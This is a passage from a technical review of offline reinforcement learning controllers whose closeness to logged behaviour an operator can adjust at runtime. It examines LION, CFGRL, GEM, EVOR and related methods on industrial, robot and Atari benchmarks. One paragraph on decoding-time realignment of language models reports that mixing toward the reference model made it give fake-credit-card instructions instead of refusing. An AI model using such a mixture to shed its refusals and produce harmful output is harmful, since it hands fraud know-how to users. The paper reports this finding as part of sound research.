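Swazinna and colleagues set η to 0.1 without tuning it, and other non-zero values worked about as well. A designer can check the result before deployment by comparing the policy's actions at λ = 0 with the logged ones.

Random actions in the log also complicate imitation. A model trained on squared error predicts the average action in each state, and the benchmark's random actions average zero. If 60% of the logged actions are random, an accurate imitator at λ = 0 therefore makes the old controller's moves at 40% of their size and leaves out the random ones. This may be a good way to run the plant, but it isn't quite the behaviour the operator knows.

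### Equal steps in λ are not equal steps in behaviour

A scale from 0 to 1 suggests that each step of 0.1 changes the behaviour by the same amount. An example with a single action shows that it does not. Suppose the imitation model's action is 0 and the reward equals the action a, which must lie between −1 and 1. LION's objective is then

λa − (1 − λ)a².

Setting the derivative, λ − 2(1 − λ)a, to zero gives a = λ/[2(1 − λ)], as long as this is within the limit.

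| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | 0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 moves the action by 0.06, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 moves it by 0.25. The action reaches its limit at λ = 2/3, so raising λ further has no effect. If the reward were 10a, the action would reach its limit at λ = 1/6. LION's rescaling of rewards prevents the most extreme cases, but one scale can't suit every state. In a gust, when blade position matters a great deal, the action may reach its limit at a low λ that would barely change it in calm air.

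A small two-dimensional test shows a different kind of unevenness. An agent moves around a 10-by-10 square. The reference policy heads for the nearer of two points, (2.5, 2.5) in the lower left and (7.5, 7.5) in the upper right, and 10% of its actions are random. The reward is highest at (3, 6), which is closer to the lower-left point. LION learned a policy from 40 runs of 25 steps each, and Swazinna plotted the policy's direction of movement across the square for λ in steps of 0.05.

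Up to λ = 0.3 the maps hardly changed. From 0.35 on, the agent began heading for the lower-left point from places where it had previously gone to the upper right. The upper-right destination was gone by about 0.7 to 0.75. The remaining destination moved upwards only after that, reaching the point of highest reward at λ = 1. The unresponsive part of the scale is at the bottom here, rather than at the top as in the one-action example. In between, the change was abrupt for some starting points, because an agent whose destination switches turns round and goes the other way. An operator who has seen several harmless increases therefore can't assume that the next one will be harmless too.

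Before deployment, a designer could make the scale of the operator's dial somewhat more even by spacing its marks at equal steps of the average distance between the policy's actions and the imitation model's. This distance can be calculated on logged states, without the plant. It would not indicate how far the plant's state will move, because a small change in actions can change the state greatly, as the rotor example showed.

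### Results on the industrial benchmark

The main test used the 16 industrial logs, each with 100,000 interactions. The controller observes six variables and adjusts velocity, gain and shift, which are three of the six. The reward falls as fatigue and consumption rise, and these usually move in opposite directions. Part of the penalty for an action reaches the reward only five to nine steps later. Three reference policies produced five logs each, with between 0% and 80% random actions, and the sixteenth log is entirely random. The bad policy steers the plant to an edge of its range where rewards are poor, the mediocre one keeps it around a reasonable fixed point, and the optimised one was trained by reinforcement learning.

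Swazinna ran LION's policies in the true simulator at every λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and averaged the results over five random seeds. As λ increased, the average return usually rose to a single peak and then fell, so an operator who raises λ until the return drops will usually stop close to the best value. The distance from the reference policy's actions increased with λ on every log, so an operator who wants more familiar behaviour can reliably get it by lowering λ.

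The position of the peak depended on the log:

- **No random actions, mediocre or optimised reference policy:** the policy did well only near λ = 0, and its return then fell steeply. The transition models had seen little besides normal operation.
- **No random actions, bad reference policy:** the return improved as λ rose, since almost any change was better than copying.
- **80% random actions:** the best λ was close to 1, because the models had seen much more of what the plant could do.

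The transition models also affected how much of the λ range was usable. On the log from the optimised policy with 40% random actions, the return fell only slightly as λ approached 1 when LION used the lowest of four predictions. The return dropped sharply at about λ = 0.5 when LION used the average of the four predictions, and at about 0.3 when it used a single model. A value of λ that was safe with one set of models could be harmful with another, so an operator can't rely on an old value after retraining.

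On 13 of the 16 logs, LION at its best λ matched or beat the best earlier method, and it came close on the other three. However, this comparison favours LION. Swazinna and colleagues tested it in the true simulator at 21 values of λ on each log, and the comparison uses the highest result, while the earlier methods ran only at their standard settings. The result therefore estimates what an operator could reach after a successful search on the plant. It doesn't show that LION is the better algorithm when every method gets the same amount of tuning.

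Other results from the same work suggest that tuning explains part of the advantage. Swazinna trained MOPO, an earlier method, at 26 settings on three of the logs, and on two of those logs several MOPO settings beat every setting of LION. Swazinna considered it computationally infeasible to repeat this for every method and log.

The smooth curves also need some caution because each is an average over five seeds, which may hide bumps in the return of the single run an operator watches. The logs are also easier to imitate than many real ones, because a fixed program chose all the actions that were not random. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler mention that imitation could be harder if several people had run the plant at different times, but they did not test such a log. They have published their code, with trained transition models for the fully random log, so other researchers can examine individual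 policies.

### Results on simulated robots

Swazinna's thesis adds three tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. The Swimmer robot is a chain of three segments in a fluid, Hopper has one leg, and Walker2D has two. In all three tests, the controller is rewarded for moving the robot forward quickly. Each log holds a million steps from a well-trained controller, with moderate noise added to 70% of its actions and the other 30% replaced by random ones.

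At its best λ, LION again matched the strongest earlier methods or came close, and the distance from the reference policy again increased as λ rose. The return curves were less regular. On Walker2D, the return had two peaks, with a drop of roughly a quarter between them, and eventually declined drastically. An operator who raises λ in small steps could stop at the lower peak, or continue past the dip and then reach the steep decline.

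Swazinna attributes this to less accurate transition models and to the robot having six action components, compared with two for Swimmer and three for Hopper, but no more data to learn from. Real plants often have more than six controls, so their curves may not have a single peak. Swimmer's curve also had several small peaks, which Swazinna thinks are probably due to chance, since the evaluation used only five random seeds at each λ.

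### Simpler methods that gave no usable range

Instead of using a conditioned policy, a designer could train an existing method many times and let the operator switch between the results. The 26 MOPO policies were a test of this alternative, with penalty weights from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1. On all three logs, the return rose and fell erratically across the whole range. Some settings were good, but their neighbours were often much worse, so an operator changing the weight in small steps could not tell whether a good setting was near.

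Swazinna attributes the zigzag to the separate training runs. Each run starts from different random weights and can arrive at a different way of controlling the plant, whereas LION uses the same weights for every λ. This is plausible, but MOPO also differs from LION in other ways. It trains a value function and penalises uncertainty in its transition models, so even a large penalty need not lead to imitation. A cleaner test would be to train separate copies of LION, each at one fixed λ, and compare their curve with that of the conditioned policy.

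Another candidate was RvS (Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning), in which the extra input is the return the operator wants. For every logged step, the algorithm calculates the return that followed, then trains a network to predict the action from the state and that return. At runtime, the operator enters a higher return than usual and the network produces the action that should lead to it. RvS needs neither transition models nor a value function, and operators can easily understand a request like "give me 5% more electricity".

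On the same three logs, changing the requested return had little effect on the policy's behaviour. The logged runs all had similar returns, so the network had few examples of what distinguishes a good run from an ordinary one. A plant that has run steadily for years will often have a log like this, so the failure matters for industry, even though return-conditioned methods may do better on more varied data.

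The third attempt kept LION's idea but used a value function. Swazinna and colleagues modified TD3+BC by giving λ to both the policy and the value function. The policy then learns to maximise

λ Q(s, π(s, λ), λ) − (1 − λ)(π(s, λ) − a)²,

where a is the logged action and Q is rescaled by its average size. They drew λ from the same distribution as before. On the industrial logs, the resulting policy, λ-TD3+BC, behaved almost identically at every λ. Some of these policies earned good returns, but the operator's dial had practically no effect. Swazinna and colleagues suspect that the training was unstable, with the policy and the value function each adapting to the other while both also had to cover all values of λ.

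### Why another value-based method did respond

A value function would be useful in systems where the consequences of an action take longer than any simulated run can cover. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Train Once, Get a Family*, made a conditioned policy work with one. Their method, FamO2O, is for controllers that learn from a log first and then continue learning on the real system. The policy's extra input is a *balance coefficient*, which plays the same part as w in the KL formula above. Training on the log maximises the average of

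exp(w A(s, a)) log π(a | s, w),

where A(s, a) is the estimated advantage of the logged action, and w is drawn at random. With w = 0, every logged action has the same weight and the policy learns plain imitation. With w = 2, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with an advantage of 0. Once the controller is running, a second network, the *balance model*, chooses w separately for each state so as to maximise estimated value.

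Wang and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a public collection of logs. They added FamO2O to two existing algorithms, IQL and AWAC, and measured scores after the further learning on the simulated system. Across nine robot-movement logs, FamO2O raised IQL's total score from 718 to 772 and AWAC's from 648 to 715. It also improved CQL, which trains its policy in a different way.

The most informative result on whether w works as a runtime control comes from replacing the balance model's choice of w with a random number. With IQL, the total was 731 with random values and 772 with the balance model. If the policy had been insensitive to w, as λ-TD3+BC was to λ on the industrial logs, random values should have done about as well. A further sign is that, in a small maze, the balance model chose lower values of w where the log contained good examples of the route and higher values where the logged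 movements were random.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a suitable KL limit for each state allows at least as high an estimated return as one limit on the average over all states. This supports separate coefficients less than it seems to, because the proof doesn't hold the total fixed. If the separate limits have the same average as the single one, they can't do better, since the single limit already permits every way of dividing up that average. The practical reason for varying w has to be that estimates are more reliable in some states than in others, which is also why SPIBB did so well in the three-action example.

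Several differences could explain why FamO2O responded to its input and λ-TD3+BC did not:

- **The value function:** FamO2O's value function does not take w as an input, so it has one thing to learn. In λ-TD3+BC it has to learn a different set of values for every λ.
- **The use of estimated values:** with IQL and AWAC, FamO2O only reweights actions that are in the log. TD3+BC moves the policy's own action in whatever direction the value function rates higher, which can lead it away from the data.
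- **Extreme settings:** Wang and colleagues avoid very large values of w because of extrapolation error. In λ-TD3+BC, about a third of the draws lie within 0.01 of λ = 1, where almost nothing holds the policy near the log, and the resulting errors can spread through the shared network.
- **The test systems:** the robots in these tests move without random disturbances, while the industrial benchmark has noise, delays and hidden variables.

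A value function that takes λ as an input is not enough to cause λ-TD3+BC's failure on the industrial benchmark, because the method did respond to λ in Swazinna's robot tests on Hopper and Walker2D. Higher values of λ tended to take it further from the reference policy and lower its return, and some settings did much better than standard TD3+BC. The industrial benchmark's noise and delays probably contributed to the failure, perhaps by making an already delicate training process unstable. Swazinna leaves the cause open. Running FamO2O's offline stage on the industrial logs, and then sweeping w by hand, would help to settle it.

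### Setting a level of confidence instead of a distance

Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the adjustable input in the value function and have no separate policy network. The input, δ, is the accepted chance that a value is too high. Q(s, a, δ) is defined as the largest number q for which

Pr[Q*(s, a) ≥ q] ≥ 1 − δ,

where Q* is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The probability reflects the luck involved in which data ended up in the log. At δ = 0.05, for example, the true return should be at least as high as the stated value with 95% probability. The controller takes the action with the highest Q(s, a, δ), so it is cautious when δ is low and bold when δ is high.

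To train this function, the algorithm draws δ at random and moves Q(s, a, δ) towards the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′, δ₂) − α√(log(1/δ₁)/n(s, a)).

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the log contains action a in state s, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The last term is a deduction for lack of evidence, which grows as n(s, a) or δ₁ gets smaller. The rule chooses δ₁ and δ₂, neither larger than δ, to make the target as high as possible. In an exact calculation the best choice is always δ₁ = δ₂ = δ, since both parts of the target rise with δ. A neural network's values may not always rise with δ, but the maximisation pushes them towards doing so.

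The three-action example shows the effect of δ, using the same log of 100 visits as for SPIBB. With α = 2 and a single decision, the estimated values of 0, 1 and 2 fall as follows.

| δ | Leave alone | Trim | Pitch hard | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.19 | 0.63 | 0.82 | Pitch hard |
| 0.1 | −0.34 | 0.32 | −0.15 | Trim |

Lowering δ removes the overrated action because it has only two examples. A distance penalty would also discourage hard pitching, but it would do so because the technicians rarely pitched hard.

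For problems with finitely many states and actions, Hong and colleagues prove that, with a suitable α, Q(s, a, δ) stays at or below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Their neural networks could not distinguish well between logged and unlogged actions in the same state, so the practical algorithm counts only visits to states and lowers the values of unlogged actions, as CQL does. The corresponding theorem, again for finite problems, covers only the value of the best action in each state.

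Hong and colleagues let the program choose δ at runtime. After each step, it compares Q(s, a, δ) for a range of δ values with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state, and is meant to favour the δ values with the smallest mismatch. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign that this requires.) The rule tends to favour bold settings when predictions come true, because cautious estimates are deliberately lower than the reward and the next state would justify. It becomes cautious again only if the bold estimates prove wrong, and by then the controller may already have acted on them.

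In a small grid with pools of lava, this worked as intended. Movements went astray 30% of the time in the log but only 15% in the test, so risky short cuts became worthwhile. Over ten runs the program raised δ and ended up taking the short route. CQL with a strong penalty kept to the longer route that was more common in the log.

The larger test covered 17 Atari video games and compared the method with CQL, REM (another offline algorithm), a version that kept δ fixed, and an adaptive ensemble. The ensemble is based on an idea from *Offline RL policies should be trained to be adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay, Agrawal and Levine, 2022). *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023) describes this idea as a controller that starts with many possible environments and narrows them down while it runs. NEUBAY (2025), which trains a policy with memory across many models,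 follows a similar idea. Hong and colleagues' version for Atari trains several value functions from different random starting weights and switches to whichever currently predicts best.

The logs came from training DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm. A score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches DQN.

| Log | REM | CQL | Adaptive ensemble | Fixed δ | Adjusted δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
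| Random 1% of DQN's experience | 16.5 | 56.9 | 15.2 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| Random 5% of DQN's experience | 60.2 | 105.7 | 57.2 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% of DQN's experience | 73.8 | 65.8 | 75.3 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

Adjusting δ gave the highest score on all three logs, even though the averages include the early games, when the program was still searching. On the first two logs the gain over a fixed δ is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely. On the third log the interval is 69.1 to 87.2 with adjustment and 62.7 to 67.9 without, and the two don't overlap. That log comes from the period when DQN still played badly, so the result agrees with the earlier finding that caution is less useful when the reference policy is poor.

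The ensemble also adapted, but it did badly on the first two logs. Hong and colleagues explain that its members were all about equally cautious, so switching between them made little useful difference. A runtime adjustment can only help if training has produced behaviours that differ in the relevant way, as the λ-TD3+BC results on the industrial logs also showed.

δ differs from LION's λ in ways that matter to an operator. Hong and colleagues tested it only where the controller picks from a short list of actions, and left continuous controls such as blade angles to later work. They also wanted the program to set it, whereas LION leaves the choice to a person, with automation as a later option in Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler's follow-up. Most importantly, δ has no position that restores the old behaviour. At δ = 0.1 in the example above, the controller trims the blades every time, while the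 technicians left them alone on 78% of occasions. An operator could use δ to demand stronger evidence before the controller tries something, but would still need a separate way of returning to the controller they knew.

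## Simulation experiments: applying the proximity setting when actions are chosen

A designer can make it possible to return to the old controller by leaving the reference policy unchanged and storing the improvement signal separately. The controller combines the two each time it picks an action, and the proximity setting determines how much weight the improvement signal gets. The designer trains each part once, whereas LION's network had to be trained on many values of λ. At the lowest setting, the controller usually just runs the reference policy.

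### How CFGRL generates an action

Frans and colleagues built a method of this kind, CFGRL, on classifier-free guidance, a technique that image generators use to follow a prompt more or less closely. Its policy is a flow model, like the ones in Flow Q-Learning. To train it, the algorithm takes a logged action a and some random noise a₀ and mixes them in a random proportion t:

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta.

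The network receives the state, t and the mixture aₜ, and learns to predict a − a₀, the direction from the noise to the action. At runtime, the controller starts from fresh noise and takes 16 small steps in the directions the network predicts. The starting noise determines which of the technicians' habits the controller follows, and the controller rarely chooses an action between two of them.

CFGRL also needs a value function, which the designer trains on the log beforehand and uses to label the logged actions. An action is "good" if its estimated advantage is at least zero, meaning it is no worse than the reference policy's average in that state, and "bad" otherwise. The label is an extra input to the flow network, and the algorithm blanks it out in 10% of training examples. The network learns to imitate all logged actions when the label is blank, and only the better ones when the label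 is "good".

At every step, the controller computes both directions and combines them using a weight w:

v = (1 − w) v(blank) + w v(good).

At w = 0 the controller imitates the logged actions as a whole, and at w = 1 it imitates the good ones. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between these two behaviours. In terms of the proximity setting λ, w = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5 and w = 3 to λ = 0.75.

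The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Among good actions, an action's probability is its ordinary probability β(a) times the chance that it is good, divided by a constant. The logarithms of the two probabilities therefore differ by the logarithm of that chance, plus a constant. Adding w times this difference to log β(a) leads to the policy

π(a) = β(a) f(A(a))ʷ / Z,

where A(a) is the advantage, f(A) is proportional to the chance that the action is good, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If f is the exponential function, this is the KL-regularised policy from the theory section.

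### What the improvement theorem guarantees

Frans and colleagues prove that this policy performs at least as well as the reference policy for any w ≥ 0, provided the advantages are exact and f is bounded, never negative and never decreasing. In any single state, the new policy's average value is the reference policy's average of Q·fʷ divided by its average of fʷ. Q and fʷ rise together, so their covariance can't be negative, and the result is at least the reference policy's average of Q. Taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the reference policy is therefore never worse than following the reference policy throughout. The policy improvement theorem extends this from one action to the whole run.

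The improvement holds in every state rather than on average over the states in the log, so there is no penalty for visiting new states, unlike in the bound with the factor of 19,800. As with that bound, an operator has only estimates of the advantages.

The theorem also compares each w only with w = 0. In the three-action example, correct estimates would make the return rise steadily with w. Over several decisions, however, the return can fall again if an operator sets w too high, even when the value function is correct. Suppose the technicians used two operating modes equally often. Mode A always returns 10. Mode B returns 20 or −10 depending on a follow-up action, which the technicians picked at random, so B averaged 5. With exact advantages and an exponential f, the return is 7.5 at w = 0, 13.2 at w = 0.1 and 10.1 at w = 1. At w = 0.1, the controller usually picks the better follow-up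 action in B and still uses B often. At w = 1, it almost always chooses A, because the advantages reflect the technicians' poor results with B.

### Why w matters when theory says it shouldn't

CFGRL's yes-or-no label creates a gap between the theorem and the experiments. With this label, f is 1 for good actions and 0 for bad ones. Raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so the ideal policy is the same for every w above 0, and an operator could turn the effect of w on or off but not adjust its strength. In the three-action example, trimming and hard pitching count as good because their estimated values exceed the average of 0.24. The ideal policy trims 91% of the time and pitches hard 9% of the time, with a true return of 0.73, whether w is 0.01 or 100.

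Frans and colleagues acknowledge this and report that varying w still improved performance. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the controller applies w to unfinished actions. Halfway through the 16 steps, an action is still partly noise, so its chance of turning out good is between 0 and 1. Raising that chance to the power w therefore changes it, and a higher w steers the controller away from actions that might turn out bad.

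The theorem doesn't cover this effect, which can make the controller choose actions that aren't in the log. Suppose the logged blade adjustments in some state average 0 degrees and the good ones average 2, with the same bell-shaped spread. The combined steps then produce adjustments that average 2w degrees, or 6 degrees at w = 3, even if nobody has ever moved the blades that far. The ideal policy can't do this, because it gives no probability to actions that the reference policy doesn't take. Frans and colleagues note that a designer could replace the yes-or-no label with another criterion, so that the ideal policy depends properly on w.

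### Results on OGBench and Robomimic

The experiments tested CFGRL on nine tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated navigation and manipulation problems, and eight from Robomimic, which has logs of people steering a simulated robot arm. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the tasks, averaged over four training runs. AWR (advantage-weighted regression) imitates logged actions but gives more weight to those with a high estimated advantage.

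| Task | AWR with a diffusion policy | Flow Q-Learning | CFGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one skilled operator | 15.6 | 4.4 | 50.0 |
| Square, several operators | 3.3 | 1.1 | 16.7 |
| Can, several operators | 64.4 | 41.1 | 77.8 |
| Ant soccer | 14.2 | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 5.0 | 37.5 | 19.2 |
| Large point maze | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.0 |

CFGRL had the best or joint best result on all eight Robomimic tasks and on five of the nine OGBench tasks. Some scores are very uncertain. For example, CFGRL's score on the large point maze has a standard deviation of 43 points.

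This comparison is fairer than the one between LION and earlier methods, because Frans and colleagues tried several settings of every method, five each for CFGRL and Flow Q-Learning and four for AWR. CFGRL has the advantage of needing only one training run for all five settings, but choosing among them still required success rates from the simulator. The lowest w in this comparison was 1, so the results don't cover the range between 0 and 1, where a cautious operator would start.

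A second version of CFGRL needs no value function, because the label is a goal the robot should reach. The unlabelled network imitates everything in the log, while the labelled one imitates actions that later led to the goal. The factor f is the probability of reaching the goal, which takes many values, so w matters in theory as well. Ordinary goal-directed imitation corresponds to w = 1. Raising w from 1 to 3 improved the average success rate on 17 of the 24 tasks, lowered it on three and left it unchanged on four. The success rate in the largest point maze rose from 4% to 30%, and the worst drop on any task was from 46% to 41%.

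Frans and colleagues also varied w on the 17 of these tasks that don't use camera images. Success generally increased with w, but on some tasks it declined beyond a certain point, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. They caution that they tested CFGRL only in simulation, that their theory assumes exact advantages and sampling, and that the method doesn't replace full reinforcement learning.

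### Steering with the slope of the value function

CFGRL's label records whether an action is better than average but not by how much. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces QGF, which also uses the size of the estimated value. QGF trains a flow policy purely by imitation and trains a value function separately. At each runtime step, it adds a multiple of the value function's slope to the flow policy's direction, which shifts the controller towards actions with higher estimated values.

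A value function learns only from finished actions, so its slope at an action that is still part noise is unreliable. In a one-dimensional example, using that slope led to the wrong action at every weight tested. QGF instead takes one large step to estimate the finished action and uses the slope there. Zhou and colleagues report that it beat earlier runtime methods and was competitive with the best methods that optimise the policy during training. They found the single large step more effective than running all the remaining steps, because it ties the action less tightly to the logged data. This looser tie also makes the weight a less faithful measure of closeness to the log.

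*Test-time Multi-agent Coordination by Decomposed Value Gradient Flow* (2026) uses value gradients to refine the actions of simulated agent teams, with the number of refinement steps set at runtime. In four combat scenarios, a few steps worked better than none, but the best number varied between scenarios, so the paper recommends a small validation sweep at deployment. Even with zero steps, the method does not quite imitate the logged behaviour, because it still picks the best of several sampled actions.

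### Choosing among sampled actions

A simpler way to use a value function is to draw N actions from the imitator and take the one with the highest estimated value. An action must be among the N samples to be chosen, so no action can become more than N times as likely as it was under the imitator, whatever the value function.

The limit is only reassuring for small N. The table applies the method to the three-action example, in which the network overrates hard pitching.

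| N | Leave alone | Trim | Pitch hard | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.43 |

The method performs best with six samples, earning more than twice what any KL penalty achieved on this problem. It uses only the ranking of the estimates, so the degree to which the network overrates hard pitching has no effect. But with 32 samples, the overrated action is among them about half the time, and the controller always takes it when it is.

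**EVOR.** Espinosa-Dice, Brantley and Sun (2025), in *Expressive Value Learning for Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine this kind of selection with a richer value model. Their method, EVOR, trains one flow model to imitate the log and another to generate possible returns for an action. Three parameters are adjustable at runtime:

- **N_π** is the number of candidate actions. At 1, the controller runs the imitator.
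- **τ_R** sets how the controller turns an action's sampled returns z into a single value, τ_R log(average of exp(z/τ_R)). A high τ_R gives roughly the average return, and a low one gives nearly the best.
- **τ_Q** sets how strictly the controller prefers high values. It picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ_Q). A very high τ_Q makes the choice random, which again amounts to running the imitator.

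With many candidates, τ_Q acts like a KL penalty with w = 1/τ_Q, so it would suit an operator's dial, while the designer could fix N_π as a limit. τ_R is more dangerous to adjust. Suppose one action always returns 10 and another returns 0 or 15 with equal chance. The first has the better average, but at τ_R = 1 the second is valued higher, at 14.3. That value is correct if the technicians' later choices determined the return, because the controller can repeat the good ones, but wrong if the wind did. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues derive the formula for systems without random disturbances, whereas a turbine is subject to random changes in the wind.

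The experiments compared EVOR with Q-chunking, a similar method with a conventional value function, on 25 OGBench tasks in five groups of five. EVOR had the highest average success rate in four groups and tied for the highest in the fifth. In one maze group it averaged 50%, compared with at most 9% for Q-chunking. In another group it averaged 15%, but almost all of that came from a single task where it reached 67%, and Q-chunking did better on two of the other four. Since both methods select among samples, the comparison is evidence for EVOR's value model rather than for its runtime parameters. Separate tests of those parameters showed that success rose with more candidates and then levelled off, and that a high τ_Q returned performance to the imitator's level.

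**GEM.** Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, address the danger of large N directly. Their controller draws candidates from an actor trained to favour logged actions with high advantages. It also uses a separate model of the logged behaviour and several value functions, and gives each candidate the score

(average value) − c × (disagreement between the value functions) + w_p × (familiarity).

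Familiarity is the logarithm of the action's probability under the behaviour model, rescaled across the candidates to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The operator can change N, c and w_p without retraining. Raising c makes the controller avoid actions whose value is uncertain, while raising w_p makes it prefer actions common in the log. In the experiments, raising w_p typically reduced both the number of unfamiliar actions and the return.

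The rescaling keeps w_p comparable between states, but it also gives the least unfamiliar candidate a high familiarity score even when every candidate is unlike anything in the log, as may happen in a record storm. An alarm for this danger would have to use the unscaled probability.

Wang and colleagues tested GEM on the D4RL logs, where a score of 0 matches random behaviour and a score of 100 matches expert behaviour. IQL is the closest comparison because GEM's training builds on it.

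| Task | IQL | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Robot movement, average of nine logs | 81.63 | 89.65 |
| Ant maze, average of six logs | 57.17 | 66.28 |
| Point maze, average of three logs | 46.23 | 88.93 |
| Hopper, medium | 67.53 | 100.08 |
| Walker2D, medium-expert | 111.72 | 109.74 |
| Ant maze, large-play | 42.00 | 37.33 |

GEM gained more than 32 points on the medium Hopper log but lost 4.67 in the large ant maze, so careful selection doesn't help everywhere. Wang and colleagues point out that long mazes often require combining parts of different logged routes, which GEM doesn't attempt. GEM also differs from IQL in its actor, so the gains don't all come from choosing among candidates. Several other methods, including Flow Q-Learning with 83.50, scored higher on average than GEM in the ant mazes.

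The best settings differed between the ant mazes and the other tasks. The value of c was 3.5 in the ant mazes and 1 elsewhere. The familiarity weight started each run at 1 and fell gradually to 0.2 in the ant mazes and 0.4 elsewhere. A turbine that operates for months has no natural endpoint, so a designer would need another rule for setting this weight.

With both the familiarity and disagreement terms in place, scores on the movement and point-maze tasks rose until N reached about 1,024 and then improved little. When Wang and colleagues removed the familiarity term at that N, the controller chose unfamiliar actions more often. Without the disagreement term, scores could fall even though the chosen actions were not much less familiar. Some overrated actions are common in the log, so an operator who increases N needs the disagreement term as well as the familiarity term.

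### Steering a controller that nobody may retrain

Some organisations approve a controller once and then forbid changes to it. Hossain and colleagues studied how to adapt such a controller to a new goal by combining it with a second policy trained for that goal. Their rule, a *product of experts*, multiplies the two policies' probabilities:

π(a) = F(a)^α G(a)^(1−α) / Z.

F is the frozen controller, G is the policy for the new goal, and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the result is F, so the proximity setting λ is 1 − α.

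The rule is equivalent to a KL penalty. Maximising the average of log G(a) minus β times the KL divergence from F, where β is here a penalty weight, gives a policy proportional to F(a) G(a)^(1/β). Setting β = α/(1 − α) and raising this policy to the power α gives the product above. Raising probabilities to a power changes how widely the actions spread but not which action is most likely. The two rules therefore give the same controller in the experiments, which always used the mean of a normal distribution, its most likely action.

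For normal distributions, that mean is a weighted average in which each policy's weight depends on its certainty. For example, suppose the frozen controller proposes 0 degrees, the new policy proposes 10, and λ is 0.1. If both have the same spread, the resulting action is 1 degree. If the new policy's spread is a third as wide, the action is 5 degrees. So if the new policy is overconfident, a setting that looks 90% conservative can move the action halfway to that policy's proposal.

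Hossain and colleagues ran 3,900 simulated episodes with four robot-movement logs and three goals, which emphasised speed, efficiency or a balance of the two. Each frozen controller was trained by behaviour cloning. Combining the policies helped in four of the 12 cases, made no clear difference in five and hurt in three. The gains were between 55 and 144 points. The three losses, all with the speed goal, were 291, 878 and 2,030 points. Hossain and colleagues judged each case by the setting and combination method that turned out best, so an operator would usually do worse. With α fixed at 0.5, the average return was 1,036, compared with 1,507 for the frozen controller, and only two of the 12 cases improved.

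They consider the main benefit to be robustness when the new policy is bad. When the new policy was completely random, the combination averaged a return of 1,500, compared with 1,411 for the frozen controller and 86 for the random policy alone. A random policy spreads its actions widely, so the product gives it little weight. When they added noise to the weights of a trained policy, however, the combination averaged only 640, which is better than the noisy policy's 194 but less than half the frozen controller's return. Such noise can make a policy wrong without making it uncertain, which may be why the weighting gave less protection.

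The results were worst on *medium-expert* logs, which mix data from a mediocre and an expert controller. According to the paper's abstract, combining the policies hurt performance in all nine of these cases at every α. In the detailed results, it hurt performance in eight of nine cases at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and in all nine at 0.9. Two Hopper cases improved at some settings. These comparisons use the robots' original reward rather than the new goals, so a loss could partly reflect the change of goal. But that can't explain the worst collapses, such as Walker2D with the speed goal, where the return fell from 4,920 to 78 at α = 0.9 and episodes ended early.

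An operator's first small step away from the old controller, from λ = 0 to 0.1, can therefore destroy nearly all of its performance. Hossain and colleagues did not test values in between. They suggest warning signs that designers could check for before deployment, including a frozen controller already close to the best possible return and large disagreement between the two policies on logged states. Neither of these signs has yet been developed into a calibrated test.

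Replacing the second policy with a value function did not make steering reliable. In the same 12 cases, Hossain and colleagues moved the frozen controller's action one step along the slope of a value function. Even at its best strength, this method beat the frozen controller in three cases and scored more than 100 points below it in seven. In five of those seven, its score dropped close to that of the new policy alone.

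### Similar controls outside logged data

Language models had a control of this kind earlier. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) mixes a model trained on human preferences with the reference model it started from. For each next word, the method adds λ times the trained model's scores to 1 − λ times the reference model's. The result approximates retraining with a different KL penalty. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the mixture gave instructions at λ = 0, refused at λ = 1 and began to lose coherence at λ = 10. Lowering λ is therefore the unsafe direction here, because the reference model is less careful. Running two models also doubles the time and memory needed. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reduces this overhead by training a single model to reproduce the mixture, and it also offers a way to adjust the model during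 use.

*Policy Gradient Guidance Enables Test Time Control* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2025) added a similar weight γ to PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error in the environment. The policy mixes a normal branch with one that ignores the state. When γ was set to 1.1 in training and then raised at runtime, returns improved on most simulated robots but dropped sharply on the more complex ones at γ = 1.3. This control is unrelated to logged behaviour. At γ = 0, the policy takes its default actions regardless of sensor readings, so an operator could not use that setting as a safe fallback.

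### Comparing the two designs

The table compares LION's conditioned policy with methods that combine separate parts at runtime.

| | LION | CFGRL | Choosing among samples | Product with a frozen controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Imitator, four transition models, and a policy trained on many values of λ | Value function and one flow policy | Imitator and value model; GEM also trains an actor | A second policy for the new goal |
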